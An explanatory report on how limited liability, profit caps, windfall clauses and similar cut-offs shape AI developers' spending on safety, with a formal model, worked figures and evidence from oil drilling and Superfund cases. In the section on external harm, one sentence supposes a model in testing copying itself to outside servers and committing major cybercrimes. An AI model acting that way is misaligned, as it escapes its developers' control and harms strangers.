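# How Limits on Gains and Losses in Extreme Outcomes Affect AI Developers' Spending on Safety

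## What does it mean for a developer's gains and losses to be cut off?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most advanced artificial intelligence and largely decide for themselves how much to spend on making it safe. The decision is partly financial, because a precaution costs money now but lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the company's owners money later. Owners who consider only their own money will pay for precautions until the next one costs more than it saves them. Economists and lawyers have studied this calculation for decades in nuclear power, chemicals and other hazardous industries, and have repeatedly raised the problem that owners' losses stop at some point while everyone else's can keep growing.

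With AI, the owners' gains may be limited too. Investors may have agreed to a ceiling on their returns, the company may have promised to share very large profits, a government may take them, or the economy may change so much that shares and contracts become worthless. Limits on both losses and gains affect how much a developer has reason to spend on safety.

### A company that cannot pay

Tarn Chemicals, an invented company, makes weedkiller next to farms. Its founders and a few relatives put in $2 million and received shares. Each share gives its holder part of the company's profits and usually a vote on how to run it. A bank lent another $1 million and took a mortgage on the plant. The bank is a creditor, which means Tarn owes it a fixed sum however well the company does, and creditors are paid before shareholders when money runs short. The plant and the cash are worth $3 million in total.

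One night a tank leaks and ruins the farms' wells and soil. A court orders Tarn to pay for the damage, which comes to $10 million, but Tarn doesn't have the money. It goes into bankruptcy, a court-supervised procedure in which a trustee sells what the company owns and divides the proceeds among the creditors. Suppose the plant and the cash bring in $3 million. The bank takes its $1 million first, because of the mortgage, and the farmers get the remaining $2 million, which is $8 million less than they are owed. The shareholders get nothing, but they keep their houses and savings because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but need not pay its debts from their other wealth. Courts occasionally make an exception and hold a shareholder liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

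The farmers suffered external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither owners nor customers of the firm. The bank chose to deal with Tarn and could have charged more interest or asked to inspect the tanks, but the farmers had no such chance. Customers are better placed than the farmers because they can stop buying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm customers from those that harm outsiders and gives AI examples. Someone harmed by following a model's faulty advice is a customer. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes, the victims are strangers to the company. Market pressure gives a company some of the incentive to protect customers that lawsuits would otherwise have to provide. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models that pressure. In its analysis, businesses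 that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which pose the greatest danger to strangers.

Tarn was also judgment-proof, which means that it had too few assets to pay full compensation for the harm it caused. In the classic treatment, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. He also described an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Because the utility can lose no more than its assets, it may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

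Limited liability is different from being judgment-proof. Limited liability is a legal rule that protects a corporation's shareholders from its first day, however rich the corporation is. Being judgment-proof means having too little money to pay for the harm one has caused, so it depends on the size of the harm. Tarn could easily have paid for a $500,000 leak. A person who has never owned a share can also be judgment-proof. In Tarn's case, limited liability made the shortage worse for the farmers because it prevented them from pursuing the shareholders' private wealth.

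### The private stake

Tarn's shareholders lose a dollar for every dollar of harm up to $2 million and nothing beyond that, so a $10 million leak and a $10 billion leak cost them the same. This is a truncated payoff, meaning a gain or loss that stops growing for the firm beyond some point but keeps growing for society. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, describe the loss side in the simplest way, with damages equal to the harm up to a cap and equal to the cap for any greater harm.

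Safety spending depends on the owners' private stake, which is the difference between what they have if no catastrophe happens and what they have if one does. Tarn's shareholders have $2 million without the leak and nothing with it, so their private stake is $2 million. That is all they save by preventing the leak, so they will weigh it against the price of a better tank. Economists use a short formal model to make this link exact.

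The owners' private stake also depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose Tarn's chemists invent a product that makes the company worth $50 million after its debts. An accident that destroyed the company would now cost the owners $50 million, so they have far more reason to look after the tanks. But if they had agreed at the start to keep at most $10 million and pass anything above that to the local hospital, the company's destruction would cost them only $10 million. An accident that cost the company $10 million would cost them nothing, because the company would still be worth $40 million and they would still have their $10 million. The hospital would receive $10 million less. A limit on gains can therefore weaken the motive to avoid a disaster much as a limit on losses does.

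Whose stake counts in a real developer is not always obvious. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, a company formed by its co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters but no economic rights, meaning no claim on the profits. A trust whose shares also lack economic rights generally elects a majority of the board. This structure deliberately separates much of the voting power from any claim on the profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The private stake is therefore one motive among several, though investors can be expected to care about it a good deal.

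### Where each cut-off begins

The table lists the main cut-offs. A profit cap limits the return an investor may receive, and the excess goes to someone else, such as a nonprofit. OpenAI once had one. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any profits that reach an extreme level.

| Cut-off | Who stops losing or gaining | At what point | Who bears or receives the rest |
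|---|---|---|---|
| **Losses** | | | |
| Limited liability | Shareholders | When their shares are worth nothing | Victims and other unpaid creditors |
| Nobody able to sue | The company and its shareholders | When victims cannot bring a claim or no court can enforce it | Victims |
| **Gains** | | | |
| Profit cap | Investors under the cap | When their return reaches the agreed limit | A nonprofit or other named recipient |
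| Windfall clause | The company, and through it the shareholders | When profits pass the agreed extreme level; they keep only part of the rest | The beneficiaries of the promise |
| Taxation or seizure | The company or its shareholders | Tax: a share of profits, from whatever level the law sets. Seizure: everything, once the government takes over | The state |
| Unenforceable claims | Anyone whose wealth consists of shares or contracts | When institutions no longer honor them | Whoever controls the assets in fact |

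These cut-offs work in different ways. Limited liability sets a maximum on owners' losses, and a profit cap sets one on their gains. Ordinary taxes and windfall clauses reduce gains without capping them, so the owners keep getting richer, but more slowly. When nobody can sue, the company's liability is zero, however much money it has. In tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose to distinguish injurers who cannot pay from those who escape being held to account. Earlier writers had treated the two as the same problem. The distinction matters for remedies because increasing a company's funds does not help victims who have no way to claim against them.

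Investors in AI already have to consider seizure, though it may look like the most far-fetched entry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks that stand out in Anthropic's filing.

### Why extreme outcomes are different

Apart from taxes, the cut-offs in the table hardly matter in ordinary business. A developer whose model gives bad advice or reproduces a copyrighted text faces claims that are small relative to the company's value, so it can pay them in full. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. He also writes that for a firm with considerable assets, insolvency limits liability only in a large catastrophe.

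A catastrophe could do far more damage than even one of the richest developers could pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic is among the richest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion in October 2026, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its stock market debut the next month brought in $81 billion. Even if the whole $81 billion went to the company (the prospectus also provided for existing holders to sell), the total of $212 billion would cover the damage from Katrina but only a little over 1% of the cost of the pandemic. The company's shares are worth something on top of its cash,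 but their price depends on future sales of AI and would probably fall steeply if AI had just caused a disaster on that scale. Insurance might not cover the rest either. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

The law is also less reliable at making developers pay for harm on this scale. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Victims must also show how the developer's conduct led to their injury, which may be hard when several companies and a malicious user contributed to it. If a catastrophe killed most of its victims or brought down the state, there would be no one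 to file a claim or no court to hear it, so beyond that point more harm would mean less liability. The developer's owners would suffer along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful apart from the company's financial losses.

Very good outcomes strain the same arrangements. A transformative outcome is a result of AI development, good or bad, that radically changes the economy and its institutions. If AI came to do most of the economy's work, its developers might earn more profit than any company has before. A high profit cap or a windfall clause would start to take money only then. Governments would also have their strongest reason to tax or seize developers' gains, and it would be hardest to know what shares issued before the change were still worth.

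### Paying in money and paying in time

An AI developer's safety spending goes beyond what its budget labels as safety. It includes the salaries of researchers who work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and the computing power they use. It also includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards against misuse, and security, especially preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Delaying a model's training or release until this work has caught up also counts.

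Anthropic did several of these at once on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next Claude. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that more than 100 technical employees would move from work on more capable models to projects focused on alignment and related aims. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay.

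The salaries of 100 people are negligible for a company with over $100 billion in hand, so the delay matters more. Anthropic's existing models stay on sale, so it loses no present revenue, but it may lose six weeks of the next model's revenue and six weeks of progress relative to its rivals. Friedman warns that a firm that moves computing power and capital into safety on its own risks losing ground to faster competitors. Anthropic similarly told its investors that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but the short November delay is a counterexample.

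Money cannot always replace time, either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that one risk listed in the filing is that models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Hiring more people helps with that only up to a point.

A profit cap lowers the cost of delaying a project for safety, but not the cost of hiring safety staff. Suppose a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of a $50 billion prize by one percentage point. On average, the delay costs the owners $500 million. If a cap lets them keep only $10 billion of the prize, the delay costs them $100 million, while the wages of safety staff stay the same. The cap leaves the owners with less to lose in a catastrophe, and so less reason to prevent one, but it also makes delay a cheaper way to prevent it. Limited liability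 also reduces what they have to lose, but it doesn't change the cost of delay.

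## How does a cut-off change what a firm spends on safety?

The theory began with people and firms who cause accidents they cannot pay for. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986) both concluded that such injurers tend to take too little care. Summers considered only injurers who judge a gamble by its average result and have no liability insurance. Shavell's model also covers injurers who dislike risk and those who can buy insurance.

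In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take to prevent an accident that would do a fixed amount of harm. More care makes the accident less likely, with diminishing returns. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the average harm, which is the probability of an accident times the harm it does. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless, a firm with enough money chooses that level because it bears both costs. A firm whose assets are less than the harm takes less care because it can lose only its assets. Shavell proved that a firm with very few assets takes no care, and that above some point care increases with assets.

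Putting the owners' private stake in place of the firm's assets lets the same reasoning cover limits on gains.

### A formula for safety spending

A specific curve makes it possible to calculate amounts. Call the probability of catastrophe without any safety spending p₀, and suppose that spending x lowers it to

p(x) = p₀ · e^(−x/c)

where e is a constant, about 2.72, and c is a sum of money that measures how expensive safety is. Spending 0.69c halves the risk, and spending another 0.69c halves it again. The early dollars do the most good, because halving a risk of 1% removes more danger than halving a risk of 0.1%.

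If the owners' private stake is S, safety and danger together cost them

x + p₀ · e^(−x/c) · S

The left part is what they spend and the right part is their average loss from a catastrophe. One more dollar of spending reduces that average loss by p(x)·S/c dollars. Owners who consider only their own money keep spending while this figure is above one and stop when it equals one. At that point the remaining risk, the probability of catastrophe left after the firm has spent what it chooses to spend on safety, is

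p* = c/S

and the spending that gets them there is

x* = c · ln(p₀S/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formulas hold as long as p₀S is larger than c. With a smaller stake, even the first dollar costs the owners more than it saves them, so they spend nothing, like Shavell's firm with very few assets.

Halving the stake doubles the remaining risk but reduces safety spending by only 0.69c, which may be a small part of the budget. The remaining risk does not depend on the starting risk p₀. Owners of a more dangerous technology spend more on safety, but they stop at the same remaining risk.

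### A developer worth $800 billion

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagined a cyberattack that uses a model from a company worth $800 billion and does $5 trillion of damage. The example here uses his figures for the developer's value and the external harm, and assumes the catastrophe also makes the company's shares worthless. It sets the starting risk at 1% and c at $1 billion, so each $690 million spent on safety halves the risk. Nobody knows the true values for AI, so the results are useful for comparison, not as forecasts.

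| What the spender counts | Amount at stake | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Average external harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake if they keep half the gains | $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.25% | $12.5 billion |
| Owners' stake if they keep all the gains | $800 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.125% | $6.3 billion |
| All losses, to owners and outsiders | $5.8 trillion | $4.1 billion | 0.017% | $0.9 billion |

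If no one intervenes, the owners spend $2.1 billion on safety. Spending another $2 billion would reduce everyone's combined average losses by about $6.3 billion, but the owners would receive less than $0.9 billion of that saving, so they don't do it. They would still spend $2.1 billion if the external harm were $50 trillion.

If limited liability protects the owners from paying for external harm and they keep only half the gains from success, they have $400 billion to lose. They spend a third less on safety than if they kept all the gains, and the remaining risk doubles. Limits on gains and limits on losses therefore both reduce safety spending, and each increases the other's effect. If the owners had to pay for the $5 trillion of external harm themselves, their stake would be $5.8 trillion, and giving up half the gains would lower it only to $5.4 trillion. The remaining risk would rise from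 0.017% to 0.019%.

The $1.4 billion figure depends on the owners paying the whole safety bill. Suppose instead that whoever receives the other half of the gains also pays half of the bill, as a government in effect does when it taxes profits after costs. A dollar of safety then costs the owners 50 cents and saves them half as much as it would if they kept all the gains, so they go back to spending $2.1 billion. Whether a profit cap or windfall clause has this effect depends on its terms, particularly whether safety spending reduces the owners' payout or only the excess that would have gone to others.

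Baker's own calculation fits the same formula with smaller numbers. It assumes a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 and much cheaper safety, and the company spends $13.3 million on safety when the full harm would justify $35.2 million. Baker puts the company's possible loss at $400 billion rather than $800 billion, reasoning that much of its value is goodwill and that claims for half its value would bankrupt it. However, $800 billion is the better measure of the shareholders' stake, because they also lose the goodwill when the company fails. The $400 billion figure is a reasonable guess at how much victims could collect.

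How much the stake matters depends on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk. If doubling the spending always halved the risk, halving the stake would raise the remaining risk by 41% instead of doubling it. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) show that a smaller stake reduces spending on care for any curve with diminishing returns, provided that paying for care does not use up the assets that victims could claim.

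### Legal standards and damage control

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that this rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the standard isn't liable. The incentive can still be too weak. Suppose courts required the $800 billion developer to spend $4.1 billion on safety. If the owners ignored the standard, they would spend $2.1 billion and face a 0.125% chance of losing $800 billion, for an average total cost of $3.1 billion. They would therefore ignore it even if complying protected them from every loss. With that protection, complying would cost less only if the company were worth more than about $2.1 trillion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan add that negligence may lose its advantage when a careless company can avoid paying by showing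 that the accident would have happened anyway.

The formula also covers only precautions that make a catastrophe less likely, not those that limit the damage, such as a system for quickly shutting down every copy of a model. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that an injurer who expects to be insolvent after an accident spends nothing on a precaution that only reduces its size. In the example, with a remaining risk of 0.125%, a shutdown system that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save outsiders $3.75 billion on average. The owners would not pay even $1 million for it, because either loss would wipe them out.

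A proportional cut in liability would leave the company some reason to spend on emergency response. If victims could recover 16% of any harm, the $5 trillion catastrophe would cost the company $800 billion and the $2 trillion one $320 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that a cap and a proportional cut have the same effect on care only when precautions affect just the probability of an accident and do not reduce the money available for damages. Limited liability therefore gives an AI developer a particularly weak incentive to spend on emergency response.

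### When safety costs time instead of money

So far, safety has cost the owners only money. It may also take time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. If safety takes time but no money, a limit on gains has a different effect.

In this example, a developer is competing for a prize, the profits that go to the market leader. Releasing its model now gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize. Several months of extra testing would lower those chances to 45% and 2%, and would cost no money. The table compares the developer's average payoffs when only the prize is at stake and when it also has an existing business that would survive losing the race but not a catastrophe.

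| Prize | Existing business | Release now | Test first | Better for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | None | $360 billion | $353 billion | Release now |
| $400 billion | None | $180 billion | $176 billion | Release now |
| $800 billion | $60 billion | $414 billion | $412 billion | Release now |
| $400 billion | $60 billion | $234 billion | $235 billion | Test first |
| $400 billion | $30 billion | $207 billion | $206 billion | Release now |

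If a firm has no existing business, halving the prize doesn't change how much it spends on safety. The owners' payoff is the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the prize, so halving the prize halves the payoff at every level of safety spending. The owners have less to protect from a catastrophe, but they also lose proportionally less by waiting. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) can therefore set the winner's benefit to 1 in its description of such a race.

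The existing business changes the result because the owners can lose it in a catastrophe but not by being slow. When the prize is $800 billion, the extra chance of winning it from releasing at once outweighs the extra danger to the $60 billion business, but when the prize is $400 billion, the danger matters more and the owners prefer to test. A limit that reduces only the prize can therefore make a developer more cautious. If the limit also halves the value of the business, the owners again prefer to release at once.

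Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a full model of the race on this structure. Each lab keeps its enterprise value if no catastrophe happens, and it may also win a prize. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the race. In the baseline case, with three labs, this total is about 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total by at least 0.083. Halving only the prize would reduce this threshold to about 0.058, while halving both the prize and the enterprise value would leave it unchanged.

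Limits on losses still matter in a race. If a catastrophe also cost the owners $100 billion of their other wealth, testing first would be slightly better than not doing so ($351 billion against $350 billion), even with the $800 billion prize and no existing business. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to full racing and that lose only their own future profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also bore any of society's losses.

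Safety takes a real developer both money and time. A profit cap may shrink the developer's safety budget but lengthen its delays, and the delays may do more to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether to go ahead at all

Shavell separates the decision to take part in a risky activity from the decision about how much care to take. A firm takes part if its benefit exceeds its spending on care plus its own average loss. Society would want the firm to count the whole average harm rather than only its own loss.

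Suppose that in the running example all the danger comes from one new model, which the developer could choose not to build. Building it costs the owners $3.1 billion on average, in safety spending and possible losses, so they will build it if they expect to earn more than that. The full cost to everyone is $9.3 billion, because the owners spend only $2.1 billion on safety and leave outsiders exposed. Spending $4.1 billion on safety would reduce the full cost to $5.1 billion.

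Assume for simplicity that the owners' earnings are the only benefit. A model that earns them $4 billion is not worth building at any level of safety spending, but they will build it anyway. A model that earns them $7 billion is worth building if they spend $4.1 billion on safety, but they will spend only $2.1 billion, and it will do more harm than good on average. More safety spending would fix the second project, but someone would have to stop the first.

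A limit on gains makes owners less willing to build a new model. If they keep only half the gains, both from the new model and from the rest of the company, they will build the model only if it would earn at least $4.8 billion. Their half would then be $2.4 billion, which just covers $1.4 billion of safety spending and an average loss of $1 billion. They would drop the $4 billion project but still build the $7 billion one, spending less on safety than before. Customers may also benefit greatly from AI, so a limit on gains could stop some worthwhile projects.

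A developer's decision to stop can depend on its rivals, because withdrawing does not remove the danger from their models. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. A developer may therefore continue a project that it would prefer to abandon if its rivals abandoned theirs.

### Why debt makes risk attractive

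The calculations above show only how much the owners would pay to avoid a catastrophe. Limited liability also affects their choice between a steady business plan and a risky one with a larger possible reward, especially when the company has borrowed money.

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price at a later date. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, describe the shareholders of an indebted company as holding a call option on the whole company, with the debt as the fixed price. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can pay it and keep everything else, or leave the company to the lenders. An option becomes more valuable when the range of possible outcomes widens, because its holder benefits from the good outcomes and can walk away from the bad ones.

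Suppose a company owes its lenders $60 billion. A steady plan is certain to make the company worth $100 billion, which leaves $40 billion for the shareholders. A risky plan has an even chance of making it worth $170 billion or $20 billion. The average is $95 billion, so the risky plan is worse for the company as a whole. But the shareholders would have $110 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $55 billion, so they gain $15 billion on average by choosing it. The lenders' average payment drops from $60 billion to $40 billion.

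Jensen and Meckling compare the shareholders' position to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of their own. They write that this is why nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in $10,000.

A profit cap makes the gamble less attractive. If the shareholders could keep no more than $50 billion, the steady plan would still give them $40 billion, but the risky plan would give them only $25 billion on average. Shareholders under a cap have less reason to pay for safety, but they also have less reason to gamble on extreme success. Limited liability without a cap gives them even less reason to pay for safety and more reason to gamble.

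Debt also reduces the private stake directly. If lenders had a claim to half the value of the $800 billion developer, its shareholders would have $400 billion to lose. They would spend $1.4 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.25%, the same as debt-free owners who keep half the gains.

Lenders can partly protect themselves in ways that strangers harmed by a catastrophe cannot. Jensen and Meckling explain that lenders who foresee the gamble will pay less for the company's bonds, so the owners bear the cost. Owners therefore have reason to accept conditions that limit dividends or further borrowing, and to pay for audited accounts. Complete protection would require conditions covering most of the company's operations, which would be expensive to write and enforce.

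Some owners borrow to leave less for victims. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, study an entrepreneur who raises money through secured debt, which the company must repay before it compensates anyone it has injured. They find that the entrepreneur takes on too much of this debt. For a given amount of borrowing, however, secured debt gives the entrepreneur more reason to take precautions than lower-ranking debt or outside shareholders would. One possible reason is that a lender who will be repaid even after an accident can charge less interest, so the entrepreneur keeps more if no accident happens. Rules that put victims ahead of lenders can therefore weaken precautions even if they reduce borrowing.

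### Why a nearly insolvent firm may be too careful

In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) found an exception to the rule that firms with too few assets take too little care. Shavell had assumed, for simplicity, that care takes effort but no money. Beard considered a firm that pays for care in cash. Victims cannot collect the money the firm has spent on a precaution if an accident happens anyway, so they bear part of its cost.

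Suppose a firm with $10 million faces a 50% chance of an accident that would do $10 million of harm. It can reduce the chance to 42% by spending $1 million on a precaution. The precaution prevents $0.8 million of harm on average, so it is not worth its price, but the firm still gains by buying it. Without the precaution, the firm loses $5 million on average. With it, the firm spends $1 million and then has a 42% chance of losing its remaining $9 million, for an average total loss of $4.78 million. The firm comes out $220,000 ahead on average because, if the accident happens, the victims receive $9 million instead of $10 million.

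Miceli and Segerson state the general rule that, for a firm that could not pay victims in full, a dollar of care costs only one dollar minus the probability of an accident. If an accident happened, that dollar would have gone to victims anyway. They also point out that when lawsuits are expensive, a firm may deliberately spend money on care until it has too little left to be worth suing.

The excessive care that Beard describes occurs only in firms with a middling level of assets. Very poor firms still take too little care, and firms that can easily pay damages take the right amount. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that the excess arises only for precautions that lower the probability of an accident. They also describe a firm that expects an accident to leave it insolvent. It spends nothing on limiting the damage, because it would not benefit from doing so, and spends too much on preventing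 the accident.

Beard's firm and Jensen and Meckling's shareholders both spend money that would otherwise go to someone else, but the firm uses it to avoid an accident while the shareholders use it to gamble. For AI catastrophes, the incentive to gamble is the greater concern. Trout reports Shavell's later observation that Beard's effect matters less when the harm is less likely. In the running example, where the remaining risk is 0.125%, the effect makes a dollar of safety cheaper for the firm by about an eighth of a cent.

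## Do firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause take less care?

A company with few assets may have more accidents simply because its equipment is old or its managers are inexperienced, so comparing rich companies with poor ones reveals little about whether limited losses make owners careless. Natural experiments give better evidence, because a change in the law alters how much some owners can lose while similar owners elsewhere keep the same rules. Researchers have found such cases in oil drilling, manufacturing and banking.

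### Texas drillers and their bonds

The operator of an oil or gas well must plug it when it stops producing, because an open well can leak oil, gas and salty water. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state usually bears the cost. Boomhower (2019) studied a June 2001 Texas law that made it harder for operators to escape this cost through bankruptcy in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. The law required every operator to post a bond, typically an insurer's guarantee to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the operator didn't clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers considered an operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, so careless and financially weak operators paid the most.

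Many operators were tiny. In the paper's online appendix, Boomhower counts 8,235 operators that produced oil or gas in the six years before the rule took effect, and two-fifths of them had annual revenue below about $86,000. Each operator had to meet the requirement when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply.

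The table shows the share of operators that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect. It covers operators that were already producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
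| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The damage fell too. Departing operators left behind 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had worked. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of operators. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled bursts of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. The number of orphan wells left by large operators, which could already pay for most of the harm they caused, did not clearly change.

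A nationwide change, such as a swing in oil prices, could have caused some of this, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no new rule. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts fell by 51% instead of 69%. The change in orphan wells was almost the same, but the estimate using Louisiana is imprecise because few operators there left the industry in those years.

The blowout figures are the weakest part of the study. They cover the whole state, so we cannot tell from them whether small operators caused the improvement. The "after" period for both blowouts and violations starts when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to post a bond. Operators may have been preparing for the rule, or something else may have changed. Boomhower checked the eight other rules that the state regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

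Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. Small operators cut their output by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In Shavell's terms, the bonds affected whether firms took part in a risky activity as well as how much care they took. The bonds also gave insurers a reason to monitor the operators, so the owners' larger stake may not explain all of the improvement.

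The rule still left operators liable for only part of the cost. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 or more wells must post a bond of $250,000. An operator with exactly 100 wells therefore posts $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas still had more than 10,000 orphan wells and another 147,000 inactive wells with a known owner. The bonds raised the most an operator could lose, and behavior improved considerably, but for many operators that maximum was still far below the cost of the harm.

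### A court ruling that protected parent companies

The Texas law increased what owners could lose, while the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* reduced what some large corporations could lose.

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the federal government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even sites that have closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, which can bankrupt the subsidiary that ran the site. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when the parent company had to pay instead. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others did so only in the rare cases that justify "piercing the corporate veil," or disregarding the legal separation between the two companies. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent is liable only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent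 itself operated the polluting facility.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. They used federal records from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Where possible, they made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. They report that ground pollution, the kind Superfund mainly targets, rose by 5–9% at the newly protected plants. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants apparently produced as much as before but took less care.

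Two further results fit the theory. Plants with no parent company gained nothing from the ruling and did not pollute more. The increase in pollution was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents were the most likely to face a bill that the subsidiary could not pay.

However, the 5–9% figure depends heavily on a statistical choice. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution at all. Akey and Appel analyzed the logarithm of pollution, and since zero has no logarithm, they first added one pound to every figure. On that scale, an increase from zero to 100 pounds counts about as much as one from 1,000 to 100,000. Poisson regression estimates the percentage change in average pollution directly, so it does not need the extra pound. With the same data and the simplest version of the test, it gives a 5% fall in pollution, with a margin of error from a 27% fall to a 25% rise.

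That does not prove that pollution stayed the same. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that Poisson regression can also perform poorly when data contain many zeros and vary widely, and that the best method differs between datasets. The amount of extra pollution, if any, remains uncertain.

The evidence on prevention is stronger because it measures whether a plant took a given step, which involves no logarithms. Akey and Appel found that newly protected plants became 15–17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce waste. Only about 5% of records showed such changes to begin with, so the drop is less than one percentage point. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline. These findings call for caution, first because the protected plants were already doing more than the others to prevent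 pollution before the ruling. The theory predicts this difference, but it means the two groups were not alike. Second, the comparison covers only eleven court regions, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could affect the results a good deal. Akey and Appel repeated the pollution test eleven times, leaving out a different region each time, and still found an increase in pollution.

They also looked for harm to the subsidiaries. More subsidiaries became high credit risks, but the researchers found no statistically significant rise in the number that closed.

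### Moving the danger to a firm with less to lose

Owners can also escape liability by moving dangerous work to a company that could never pay for the harm. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when companies increasingly faced lawsuits over diseases that appear decades after exposure. They found that the number of small companies grew faster in industries where workers were more exposed to carcinogens, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20%.

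The comparison is less convincing than those from Texas and *Bestfoods*. No single change in the law separates the industries, and other developments, such as the workplace safety law of 1970, could also have favored small companies in hazardous trades. Ringleb and Wiggins also did not measure how carefully companies worked, only how many there were.

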